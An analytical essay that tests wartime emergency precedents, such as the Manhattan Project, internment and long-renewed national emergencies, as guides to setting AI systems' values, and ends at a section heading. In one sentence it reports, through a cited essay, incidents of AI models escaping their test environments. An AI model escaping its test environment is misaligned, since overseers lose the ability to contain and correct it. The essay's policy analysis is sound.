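# Where wartime emergency precedents break down as guides to setting the values of AI systems

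## What is inferred from wartime, and how to test the inference

A wartime precedent is a past case in which a government shortened debate or took exceptional powers because of war or the threat of it. The United States has many, including the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In recent years writers, officials and company heads have used such cases to settle the new question of value-setting for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Value-setting means deciding which goals, limits and loyalties developers train an AI system to have, and who makes that decision.

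Developers set a system's values in stages. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) first trains a model to predict enormous quantities of text. This training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and the resulting model can imitate almost any writer, decent or vile. Post-training then narrows that range. People or other AI models compare sample answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. To guide these preferences, developers write principles on when the model should refuse a request, how it should handle a disputed political question, and whose instruction takes priority if the developer and a customer disagree. Developers also set usage rules, the terms on which they sell access, such as a ban on using the model to design weapons. These rules bind the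 customer but don't change the weights. A company can change a usage rule by amending a contract, but it usually has to train the model again to change what post-training put into the weights.

Some people want all this to go slowly. One reason is ignorance. Brianna Rosen of Oxford, whom Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* quotes, says that top experts give five different answers about whether anyone can solve alignment, the problem of making AI agents follow human intent. Another is that a small number of employees at a handful of companies write the principles for systems with hundreds of millions of users, and finding out what those users would object to takes time. The public seems to lean the same way. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that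 four in five would keep safety rules even at the cost of slower development. (Those are opinions on the speed of AI as a whole, which is only loosely tied to how long a company should spend on its principles.)

Others think the AI race, the competition between states or companies to have the most capable AI first, leaves no time for consultation. They argue that if the winner will set the values of the systems everyone else ends up using, a year of consultation may let a rival with worse values choose them. In a 2021 report, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* credits that report with a lasting influence on American policy and on who carried it out.

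### The permissive and the cautionary use

People cite wartime precedents both to argue that an emergency justifies quick decisions by a few people and to warn that people later regret decisions made that way.

The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* is a thorough example of the permissive use. It compares the March 2023 open letter, in which technologists called for a pause in AI development, with the letter Albert Einstein sent Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 about a German atomic bomb. Starting from a 5% chance that AI exterminates humanity, it proposes that the president declare a national emergency and use his war powers to place nonvoting, government-paid directors on the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors. The directors could read every internal document on AI development and would report on the risks to the president, who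 would pass the reports to Congress. They would also have some say in keeping AI projects aligned with national security, if not with human values. The order would lapse after a year unless renewed. The article adds that in a true emergency a president could ignore the Supreme Court's objections, as Abraham Lincoln did in 1861 when Chief Justice Taney ruled that he could not suspend habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention) without Congress.

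The proposal would use emergency powers to slow AI down, so the permissive use is not limited to people who want to race. It concerns who decides and how fast, and the decision could be to speed AI up or slow it down. President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, has made a similar claim about his powers. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports him saying in September 2026 that existing laws are enough to rein in AI threats, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry. Experts warned that nobody had tried such tools on frontier models.

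Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* makes the more developed cautionary argument. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean moving AI, or decisions about it, from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment, with the Manhattan Project as the extreme case. Officials can then dismiss outside experts as ignorant of what the secret systems can do. They can also take a choice between risks and benefits away from voters by declaring it a security matter. Leicht also thinks that many of those who predict securitisation stand to gain from it. Established developers would get protection from newcomers, defence contractors would get steady business, and safety advocates hope for a hearing from Republicans who dislike regulating commerce. Once everyone prepares for securitisation, the preparation helps bring it about.

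Leicht goes too far in calling securitisation irreversible. His reasons are that secrets stay secret, contractors keep their advantages and the Pentagon defends its budget. But the internet, which he lists among the technologies that largely escaped military control, grew out of a network that the Pentagon paid for. The pressures he describes could still be typical.

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) draws its cautionary tale directly from the Manhattan Project but reaches a different moral, that scientists have real influence over what they build and are therefore responsible for it.

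### Five predictions and their causes

Both uses rest on claims about what usually happens when a country feels threatened. Five of these claims matter here, and each includes an explanation of the cause.

The concentration prediction is that under threat, fewer people make decisions, and they debate them less. A threat imposes a deadline, and secrecy limits who knows enough to take part. In February 1942, ten weeks after Pearl Harbor and before any vote in Congress, Roosevelt signed the order that let the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

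Powers and rules adopted under threat outlast it, according to the persistence prediction. A new power creates offices, budgets and suppliers with something to lose, and ending it takes a deliberate act while keeping it takes none. Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War, and it was still in force in September 2026, when Phillips reported that it was due to expire that December. An expiry date of that kind is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. (A close relative of the prediction is the ratchet effect, the claim that government grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back.)

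During a war, judges know less than the generals do, a mistake could get people killed, and the president may disobey them, as Lincoln did. These weaknesses are the basis for the deference prediction, which is that courts mostly side with the executive while the danger lasts. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), for example, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had stayed in an area from which the army had excluded Japanese Americans.

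The more hopeful correction prediction is that once the danger has passed, governments review the worst decisions and repudiate some of them, because fear fades, documents come to light, the responsible officials retire and the people they harmed can organise. Congress apologised for the internment in 1988 and paid each survivor 20,000 dollars. The correction lag is the time between a decision taken under threat and its withdrawal or repudiation. In this case it was 46 years, from Roosevelt's order to the apology.

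The last prediction, called release, is that mobilised firms, people and money return to ordinary use when the emergency ends. The cause is mostly economic, since government orders stop and the firms can go back to their old trade. American car makers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and were selling them again by the end of 1945.

The permissive and cautionary arguments depend on different predictions in this list. Nobody disputes concentration, though the permissive side welcomes it and the cautionary side fears it. Permissive arguments also depend on correction and release, usually without mentioning them, because rule by a few is far easier to accept if it is temporary and somebody will correct its mistakes. The one-year limit in The New Republic's plan is meant to provide this reassurance. Cautionary arguments depend on persistence. The five predictions therefore have to be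 tested separately, since wartime may be a good guide to AI for some of them and not for others.

### How to test an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy starts from two cases that are alike in some known respects and infers that a further feature of the first is plausibly true of the second too. David Hume held that such an argument weakens in proportion to the differences between the cases. Most people argue about precedents this way, with one side listing similarities and the other listing differences.

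Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) explains that counting likenesses and differences goes wrong because some of them have nothing to do with the conclusion. In one of its examples, the House of Lords held in 1932 that the maker of a bottle of ginger beer was liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in it. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift. However, a workman injured by a defective crane lost his case, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but that resemblance had no bearing on liability.

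The philosopher Mary Hesse put much of this into rules in 1966. She required that the feature carried over to the new case be causally connected, in the old case, with the known likenesses, and that the new case not lack any essential property or causal relation of the old one. Physicists had modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, for example, and in Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Bartha objects that nobody can say what is essential until they know which conclusion is being drawn. His own account, from 2010, requires a clear connection in the old case between the known likenesses and the predicted feature, which he calls prior association. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, which means that there is no critical disanalogy.

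To test a prediction drawn from a wartime precedent, we can identify what produced the outcome in the old case and check whether it is present in the new one. A difference between the cases is a disanalogy if it removes or weakens that cause, and the precedent then no longer supports the prediction. Other differences, however striking, don't affect that support.

The New Republic article, for example, has to deal with an awkward precedent. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, even in wartime, without the approval of Congress. The article replies that the steel companies were only making steel, whereas AI companies may be making a threat to the existence of the state. That difference is real, but it doesn't answer the Court's objection, which was that the president had acted without Congress. Two other points in the article are stronger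 replies. The directors it proposes would leave the companies in private hands, so there would arguably be no seizure. Congress may also have already given its approval through the Defense Production Act, although the experts' warning about untried tools applies here.

Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes a routine that the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended to officials in their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. When someone then brings up a precedent, the officials list how it resembles the present and how it differs. May wanted at least three similarities and three differences written down before anyone moved on. NASA's history office, in its outline of the method, adds that officials should ask what new evidence might change a presumption.

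Donato's example of success is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but the comparison between an American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped to persuade Kennedy against a hasty strike. The two attacks differed in almost everything except surprise, but the moral argument depended on surprise. A list of differences alone would not have shown that. Three differences that don't affect the cause matter less than one that removes it, so listing the differences is only the first step, and Bartha's question still has to be asked about each one.

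A prediction that passes the test is only plausible. Bartha (2020) grants that there is no universal formal schema for reasoning by analogy, so someone has to judge in each case what the cause was. Easwaran, in *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book, remarks that people typically use analogies in fields they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. AI fits that description fairly well.

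A difference between two cases can also strengthen a prediction from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is a closer match to those lakes than ancient Mars was, because it is colder. But cold works against life, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than for life on Mars today.

### What critics say about the Manhattan Project comparison

The Manhattan Project is the wartime precedent that comes up most often in AI debates. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects some official uses of the comparison. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the project to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race "Manhattan Project 2". Several critics attacked the comparison in the autumn of 2026.

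Their most common complaint is about ownership. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings polar opposites because the American government started the bomb project, oversaw it, understood the science and controlled the technology afterwards. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a Foreign Affairs essay, adds that inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the ingredients of AI, and that private companies develop AI faster than states can regulate it. The historian Adam Tooze focuses on motive in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of his Financial Times essay, observing that the leading figures were once scientists, soldiers and officials but are now businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and asked for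 the pace of development to be managed, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect a fragile monopoly.

This difference does affect a cause. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping the AI boom might well do so, which bears directly on the release prediction because a government can cancel its own orders but cannot as easily return private investors' money to its former uses. Still, the contrast is less clear than Tooze makes it. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent 5.5 trillion dollars on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and he says that contractors who received much of the money worked to keep Washington on alert, so private interests came to have a large stake in that race too. The Manhattan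 Project of 1942 to 1945 may be the wrong period of nuclear history to compare with AI.

Gibbons quotes the Foreign Affairs essay's claim that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to releasing a powerful, improvable capability to the public. The harm from AI would come later, through whoever misuses the model. But she still sees a similarity in how much one person can decide. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies each decide alone which models to release.

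AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima. According to Minval Politika's version of the Foreign Affairs essay, reports of models escaping their test environments alarmed Washington but are unlikely to sustain political pressure for oversight, because the reported incidents were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage. If correction depends on a harm that everyone can see, this is a serious difference from the wartime case.

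Other objections concern how the comparison affects people who hear it. Tooze thinks it consoles them, because everyone knows how the story ended. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that it makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic. Both may be right, but a comparison that misleads people in these ways can still yield a correct prediction. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) raises a more fundamental objection, arguing that the leading companies are fighting over market share and that it is misleading to project their contest onto nations. If so, part of the threat that is supposed to justify emergency decisions is commercial rivalry.

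The comparison also has defenders. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) used Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to examine why scientists kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity, and found their reasons eerily similar to those of AI developers today. He concludes that somebody will very probably build superintelligent AI if it is feasible. The ownership objection barely weakens his argument, because the fear that someone else will build it first does not depend on who pays the builder.

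### Four differences that could break the predictions

The critics compare AI with one project. Four differences apply to wartime precedents more widely, and each threatens different causes.

Wars generally end, and a surrender or an armistice makes it clear to everyone that the emergency is over, but an AI race may have no clear end. A lead lasts only until a rival's next model, and the Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 describes a race without specifying an end point.

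Trained values can last and take effect without officials to carry them out. Roosevelt's order had no effect until soldiers carried it out, and any of them could in principle have refused. A value in a model's weights shapes every answer of every copy, whether or not the person who chose it is still in their job. In the worst case the result is lock-in, where nobody can realistically change a set of values or a distribution of power anymore.

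Private developers hold much of the power because they train the models and write the principles, and the American government has shown little interest in taking over. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

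The fourth difference is pace. Developers replace their models within months, while courts and legislatures take years to act. Rosen includes speed and persistence among her reasons for thinking that past technological revolutions are poor guides to AI.

| Difference | Causes it threatens | Causes it leaves alone or strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| No clear end | Correction: fear has no moment at which to fade. Release: no date arrives on which emergency orders stop. | Deference: judges' reasons for caution last as long as the danger does. |
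| Values that last and act | Correction: a ruling or an apology does not alter weights. Persistence: trained values need no office or budget to keep them going. | Concentration: deadlines and secrecy work as before. |
| Private power | Concentration: a few company heads already decide, threat or no threat. Deference: a company is not the executive. Release: much of the money is private. | Persistence: suppliers still have something to lose. |
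| Pace | Correction: evidence about a model may arrive after its replacement. Persistence: a value may disappear with the model that held it. | Concentration: deadlines become shorter. |

Correction appears in three of the four rows, which is a problem for the permissive use because it depends on that prediction most. Persistence is harder to interpret. Trained values don't need the offices and budgets that sustained wartime powers, but they may last for other reasons, so the absence of the old cause doesn't show whether they will persist.

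## American emergencies that outlived their wars

Correction and release both assume that the emergency ends and that everybody knows it. American law lets us check that assumption, because presidents declare national emergencies in dated documents, and each declaration stays in force until somebody ends it or lets it lapse.

### The emergency of December 1950

President Truman proclaimed a national emergency on 16 December 1950, a few weeks after China entered the Korean War. His proclamation mentioned Korea but described a much wider danger, "world conquest by communist imperialism". The armistice of July 1953 stopped the fighting in Korea, but the wider danger remained and no president ended the emergency.

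President Truman's emergency was still in force twenty years later, along with three others. *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), from the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, lists the others as Roosevelt's, from the bank crisis of March 1933, and two that President Nixon had declared, over a postal strike in 1970 and a currency crisis in 1971. Together the four emergencies activated 470 provisions of federal law, which allowed a president to seize property, send troops abroad, impose martial law and take over all transport and communications. Most Americans had lived under emergency rule all their lives, and few of them were aware of it.

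Most of the powers went unused, but presidents used some of them for purposes unrelated to Korea. The Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), the same body under a new name, recounts that President Johnson used emergency powers in January 1968 to control American investment abroad because of a balance-of-payments crisis. In February 1971, President Nixon used the same authority to suspend the Davis-Bacon Act, which sets minimum wages on federally funded construction.

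When the committee began, its investigators knew of one emergency, Truman's, and at least 200 emergency powers. Nobody in Congress or the executive branch had a complete list. Compiling one by hand would have meant reading 86 volumes of statutes, so the staff searched a copy of the federal code that the Air Force kept on computer tape in Colorado. They used words such as "invasion" and "insurrection", and two teams then sorted the several thousand results.

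Their search suggests that emergency provisions can persist through inertia alone. Many of the 470 provisions had no office or supplier to defend them and lasted because hardly anyone knew there was anything to end.

Congress took up the question when it did largely because of other events. Little, writing for History.com, quotes Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, who points to the bombing of Cambodia, Watergate and the disclosure of the FBI's covert operations against domestic political groups, all coming to light at about the same time. The foreign threat had also eased. In its 1973 paper, the committee cited détente with the Soviet Union and China and the end of American involvement in Indochina as reasons emergency government was no longer necessary. The Cold War itself lasted about another sixteen years. Correction can therefore come before a threat is over, but in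 this case it took both a lull in the threat and a series of scandals.

### What the National Emergencies Act changed

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers based on the four old emergencies, effective September 1978. Truman's emergency therefore took nearly 28 years to correct, and part of it survived even then. The financial embargo on Cuba rested on both Truman's emergency and the Trading With the Enemy Act of 1917. In 1977 Congress restricted new uses of that law to wartime but allowed existing ones to continue, and presidents kept renewing its use against Cuba each year.

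Congress could have repealed the emergency statutes outright, which was one of the options the committee had looked at. It kept nearly all of them and regulated how a president turns them on. The U.S. Congress lets the president declare an emergency alone, provided that he sends the proclamation to Congress at once and publishes it. He must also name the statutes he means to use. The Act doesn't define an emergency. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 statutory provisions that a declaration now unlocks, including powers to shut down communications facilities and to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. (The committee's 470 included provisions for wartime, so the two counts don't show that the powers shrank by 70%.)

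An emergency declaration ends on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before, publishes a notice continuing it. The president can renew it any number of times. Every six months, each house of Congress is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

Under the original Act, both houses could end an emergency by simple majority, with a concurrent resolution that needed no presidential signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional because they changed the law without giving the president the chance to sign or refuse. In 1985, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency that a president wants to keep now takes two-thirds of both houses, a majority that *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls effectively insurmountable.

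In 2019, Congress passed a resolution to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall that it had repeatedly refused to fund. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds, and the emergency continued. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but President Biden, who had already planned to end that emergency a month later, signed the resolution. The Covid-19 emergency is the only one of the 91 declarations in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* that Congress ended.

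The two-thirds rule can't be the whole explanation, because for decades Congress hardly tried to end emergencies. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* notes that earlier reporting found no evidence of proper six-monthly reviews. Members had little reason to hold them, since most declarations imposed sanctions on foreigners whom few voters cared about, and a member who voted to end one would have had to justify easing pressure on a dictator.

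### Renewal as a routine

About 48 national emergencies were in force in mid-2026. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives that figure, and the status notes in the Brennan Center's list, which runs to 24 June 2026, give nearly the same total. Trump declared another on 27 August, to protect the power grid from foreign-made equipment, according to Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент*. The oldest is the emergency President Carter declared on 14 November 1979, ten days after students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but Trump renewed the emergency in November 2025, when it was almost 46 years old. About half of the emergencies in force are more than ten years old, and a dozen are more than twenty.

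Nearly all of the forty-eight emergency declarations use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law that lets a president block trade and freeze property to meet a foreign threat. Goitein says that presidents have treated this law from the start as a general power to impose sanctions and that Congress has largely acquiesced. A power Congress wrote for emergencies has therefore become an ordinary tool of foreign policy. That is a kind of persistence, but it is less serious than forty-eight suspensions of normal government would be.

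Renewing an emergency no longer depends on the facts that justified declaring it. In 2014 President Obama cancelled the substantive provisions of the 2003 emergency on Iraq, but he and his successors kept renewing the emergency itself, most recently in May 2026. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorise President Trump's worldwide tariffs, and he ended them by order. A month later he renewed the emergency on which he had based them. He had also extended his energy emergency in January without adding any explanation, as Diamond observes.

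Julie Myers Wood, who worked on terrorism sanctions at the Treasury after the attacks of September 2001, has described how this happens. Truthout quotes her as saying that nobody decided the framework should be permanent, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". A president who lets a terrorism emergency expire will get the blame for the next attack, whereas one who renews it pays nothing. (Truthout is on the left. City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, from the right, also describes executive power as having only expanded since 2001.)

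Some emergencies ended after an event that everyone could recognise as the end of the danger, or at least the beginning of it. The first President Bush revoked the 1985 emergency on Nicaragua in March 1990, soon after the Sandinista government lost an election. He revoked the one on Panama in April 1990, a few months after American troops removed Manuel Noriega, and the one on South Africa in July 1991, as parliament there was repealing the apartheid laws. The Hurricane Katrina emergency lasted less than two months. No such event can end weapons proliferation, drug trafficking, terrorism or hostile hacking, and the emergencies that presidents declared over them in 1994, 1995, 2001 and 2015 are all still in force. The Iranian emergency of 1979 is one exception, because it has continued for 45 years after the hostages came home, but the pattern fits the correction and release predictions, which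 depend on a visible end.

### The ratchet effect and its critics

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the ratchet effect its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In his account, government is already growing slowly, for ordinary reasons, when a war or depression arrives. The public demands action, and officials respond with new agencies, taxes and controls. They prefer commands to taxes because conscription or a price ceiling hides costs that a tax would reveal. When the crisis passes, the government gives up much of what it took on, but not all of it. Some agencies survive, with clients who depend on them. Rulings that upheld measures the courts would once have struck down still stand. People have also got used to a larger government, and some have come to approve of it, so public opinion is already different when the next crisis begins.

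Higgs claims that government is larger after a crisis than it would have been without one. Because government was growing anyway, comparing its size before and after the crisis is not enough to show this. Nobody can directly observe how large it would have been without the crisis.

The Senate committee's history of the Trading With the Enemy Act closely fits the prediction that emergency powers persist. After the victory of 1918, President Wilson gave up his wartime authority and asked Congress to repeal the emergency statutes. Only a food-control measure and the Trading With the Enemy Act remained, but the Act proved to be the most important of the statutes. Fifteen years later, Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country, although Congress had written it for war with Germany. The House passed the bill confirming his action after 38 minutes of debate, without having seen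 the text. Many of his officials had run the economic mobilisation of 1917 and 1918, and they built the first New Deal agencies on the same pattern.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that ratchets of this kind are common. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and *Terror in the Balance* (2007), where they focus mainly on civil liberties, they ask why powers would accumulate in a crisis and persist after it ends, and they find most answers weak. If every emergency had permanently removed some liberty, Americans would have very little left after two centuries of emergencies, yet speech and criminal defendants have more protection now than in 1800. Posner and Vermeule also think the theory assumes that people are oddly foolish, since citizens who know that emergency powers persist would consider this before agreeing to them. And if a measure does survive, the public may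 have found that it works.

Posner and Vermeule are partly right. Habeas corpus returned after the Civil War, and the government let Japanese Americans leave the camps. For the standing powers of the presidency, however, the National Emergencies Act provides the mechanism for persistence that they miss. A president can start or renew an emergency alone, while ending one against his will takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. Congress had designed the Act to make ending emergencies easy, but the Supreme Court undid that design seven years later.

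Their last point is harder to answer. Congress may tolerate sanctions emergencies because it thinks sanctions are useful. If so, the emergencies have lasted because they turned out to be a convenient way of doing something popular, and Higgs would have to argue that people approve of sanctions only because they have got used to them. He does argue this, but it is difficult to test because opinion polls don't show whether people approve out of habit or because experience has persuaded them.

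### What came back after 1945

Federal spending is the easiest part of the ratchet to measure. According to the historical tables of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget agency, the government spent about 9.6% of GDP in the fiscal year 1940. The share peaked at about 42.7% in 1944 and was down to about 11.4% by 1948. The rise was 33.1 percentage points, of which 1.8 remained:

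(11.4 − 9.6) ÷ (42.7 − 9.6) = 1.8 ÷ 33.1 ≈ 0.05

About a twentieth of the wartime increase remained three years after the war. The armed forces shrank almost as fast, from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1948. Both declines are strong evidence for the release prediction, at least in a war that ended with the surrenders of Germany and Japan.

The fraction depends on the choice of years and units. Higgs counts the Depression as a crisis too, and if the calculation starts in 1930, when Washington spent only about 3.4% of GDP, about a fifth of the rise remained in 1948. In dollars unadjusted for inflation, spending went from 9.5 billion in 1940 to 92.7 billion in 1945 and 29.8 billion in 1948, so about a quarter of the increase remained, although much of that reflects higher prices and a larger economy. Spending climbed back to about 20% of GDP during the Korean War and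 has never been much below 16% since the armistice. A series that runs to 1956 instead of stopping in 1948 therefore shows a permanent military establishment rather than a demobilisation. The Cold War caused this second rise, so it isn't really a leftover of the Second World War, but it does show how short the interval between the two rises was.

Higgs responds to the 1948 figure by saying that budgets measure the size of government, and he is more interested in its scope, the range of decisions officials have authority to make. Some tools the war produced stayed in use after wartime spending had ended. For example, employers began withholding income tax from most workers' pay in 1943, and they still do.

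Emergency legal powers outlasted the Second World War far more than emergency spending did. Between 1944 and 1948 the government gave up about 95% of the extra share of the economy it had taken on during the war, but Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 remained in force through the war, the demobilisation and the next two wars. This difference makes sense because spending has to come out of taxes every year, and in 1945 millions of soldiers wanted to go home and their families wanted them back. A dormant statute costs nothing, so nobody campaigns against it. Legal authority is therefore much more likely to persist than spending or troop levels, and anyone who cites the Second World War as a warning about AI should specify which of these they expect AI to resemble.

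### Wars without clear edges

Even the Second World War continued in American law for years after the fighting stopped. Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on 31 December 1946, sixteen months after Japan surrendered. The state of war with Germany lasted until October 1951, and the one with Japan until the peace treaty took effect in April 1952. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court allowed the government to deport a German under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, three years after Germany's surrender. The majority reasoned that the political branches decide when a war is over.

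In *War Time* (2012), the legal historian Mary Dudziak examines the blurred endings of American wars. She argues that Americans think of history as alternating between peacetime, which is normal, and wartime, which is a temporary exception. People accept measures in wartime that they would otherwise refuse, because they expect normal life and normal law to return. But Dudziak finds very few years in the twentieth century when American forces were not in some conflict, based on evidence such as the campaigns for which the military has awarded service medals. If there is hardly any peacetime, the promise that a wartime measure is temporary means much less than it appears to.

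The demobilisation figures limit how far Dudziak's argument goes. About eleven million people left the forces and factories stopped making tanks, so 1945 was a real boundary for them, whatever the legal position. Small campaigns also don't put a country on a war footing, even when those who serve in them earn medals. Dudziak is most convincing in arguing that legal authority can end years after the fighting does, or never end, which is the point that matters for emergency powers.

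An AI race with no agreed finish is more like Truman's emergency, or the ones on terrorism and hacking, than the kind of war that ended in 1945, which people usually have in mind when they compare AI with the Manhattan Project. If a president declared an emergency because a rival country was close to overtaking the United States in AI, he and his successors could renew it every year for as long as the rival kept competing. To let it lapse, one of them would have to announce that the competition no longer mattered, and the experience with terrorism suggests that few would be willing to do that.

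The comparison also weakens the case for treating such a race as an emergency. Goitein describes emergency powers as extra leeway for the president until the crisis passes or Congress has time to act. Congress has had time to act on a contest that has already gone on for years. Supporters of quick decisions can answer that legislators are too slow for systems that change within months, and that each new model is in effect a new crisis. That may be true of a sudden incident, but it is a less persuasive reason to let the executive decide what values AI systems should have, since this question has been publicly known for years and a rushed answer might last.

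### Expiry dates and who can extend them

The New Republic's plan for government directors on the boards of AI companies would lapse after a year unless renewed. National emergencies also lapse after a year unless renewed, and a dozen of them have lasted more than twenty years. A sunset clause does very little to limit a power if the person who holds it can also extend it.

A time limit on emergency power constrains a president more if the legislature has to approve any extension. In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that gives the president 30 days unless Congress extends the period. He threatened to declare a national emergency if Congress did not, but Goitein points out that none of the 137 powers available under such a declaration would have covered the city's police. Congress passed no extension, and his authority over the police expired in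 September.

Several states limited their governors' emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, lists the main changes in its October 2026 proposal on AI emergencies. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution in 2021 to limit declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere also passed limits. The governors of Kentucky and Ohio vetoed theirs, but the legislatures overrode them. This was easier than it would be in Congress, which needs a two-thirds majority, because Kentucky requires only a simple majority and Ohio three-fifths.

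Pennsylvania offers a before-and-after comparison. Starting in January 2018, Governor Tom Wolf renewed a separate emergency over opioid deaths every 90 days. After the amendment he had to ask the legislature, which declined, and the emergency ended in August 2021. The governor and the epidemic were the same, and only the renewal rule had changed. People were still dying of overdoses in large numbers, so it is unclear whether this was a good outcome. Requiring legislative approval makes a power more likely to end, but can't ensure that it ends at the right time.

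Requiring Congress to renew a power does not always limit it. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Defense Production Act since 1950. It also repeatedly extended section 215 of the Patriot Act, the 2001 provision under which the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress narrowed that provision only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden disclosed the collection, and it lapsed in March 2020. The renewal deadlines did not force Congress to reconsider these powers while it was satisfied with them, but they gave opponents a date to organise around once they had evidence to show the public.

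Cato wants states to set the rules for AI emergencies before anyone is tempted to abuse emergency powers. The Covid reforms came after governors had used such powers, and had become a partisan matter. Most state emergency laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but they often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. They let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Cato would allow a declaration only on objective findings, perhaps by a technical body independent of the company whose system caused the incident. A developer's internal warning would not be enough without outside scrutiny. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also specify in advance which powers apply to AI and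 exclude the most sweeping, such as seizing property.

Requiring fresh evidence addresses the clearest weakness of the national emergencies. A president can renew the Iraqi emergency by notice because nobody asks him what has happened in Iraq. What triggers an emergency matters even more when the decisions are about values. If an AI system brought down part of the power grid, a technical body could investigate the event, which would have a beginning and probably an end. Fear that a rival may get ahead would not qualify under Cato's rules because it is not an event of this kind. Someone would still have to create the technical body, and it would depend on the companies for access to their models and records.

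The proposal's largest gap is that it deals with governors, while a government would use federal powers to direct a frontier developer in the name of national security. The law professor Ilya Somin wants similar reforms at the federal level, with short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). A president could veto such a law, and Diamond expects that Trump almost certainly would. The 1976 Act became law after Watergate had weakened the presidency, and Gerald Ford was willing to sign it.

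Even a well-drafted sunset clause ends only the emergency authority, not the changes made under it. When the president revoked the Katrina emergency, the wage rules it had suspended applied again, and contractors could go back to following them. But if a government used an emergency order to have a developer train a model to obey certain officials or avoid certain subjects, that training could remain in the weights after the order expired. A legislature would need to set an expiry date for the changes to the model as well as for the authority, and require the developer to reverse them or justify keeping them.

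## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and a race with no stated end

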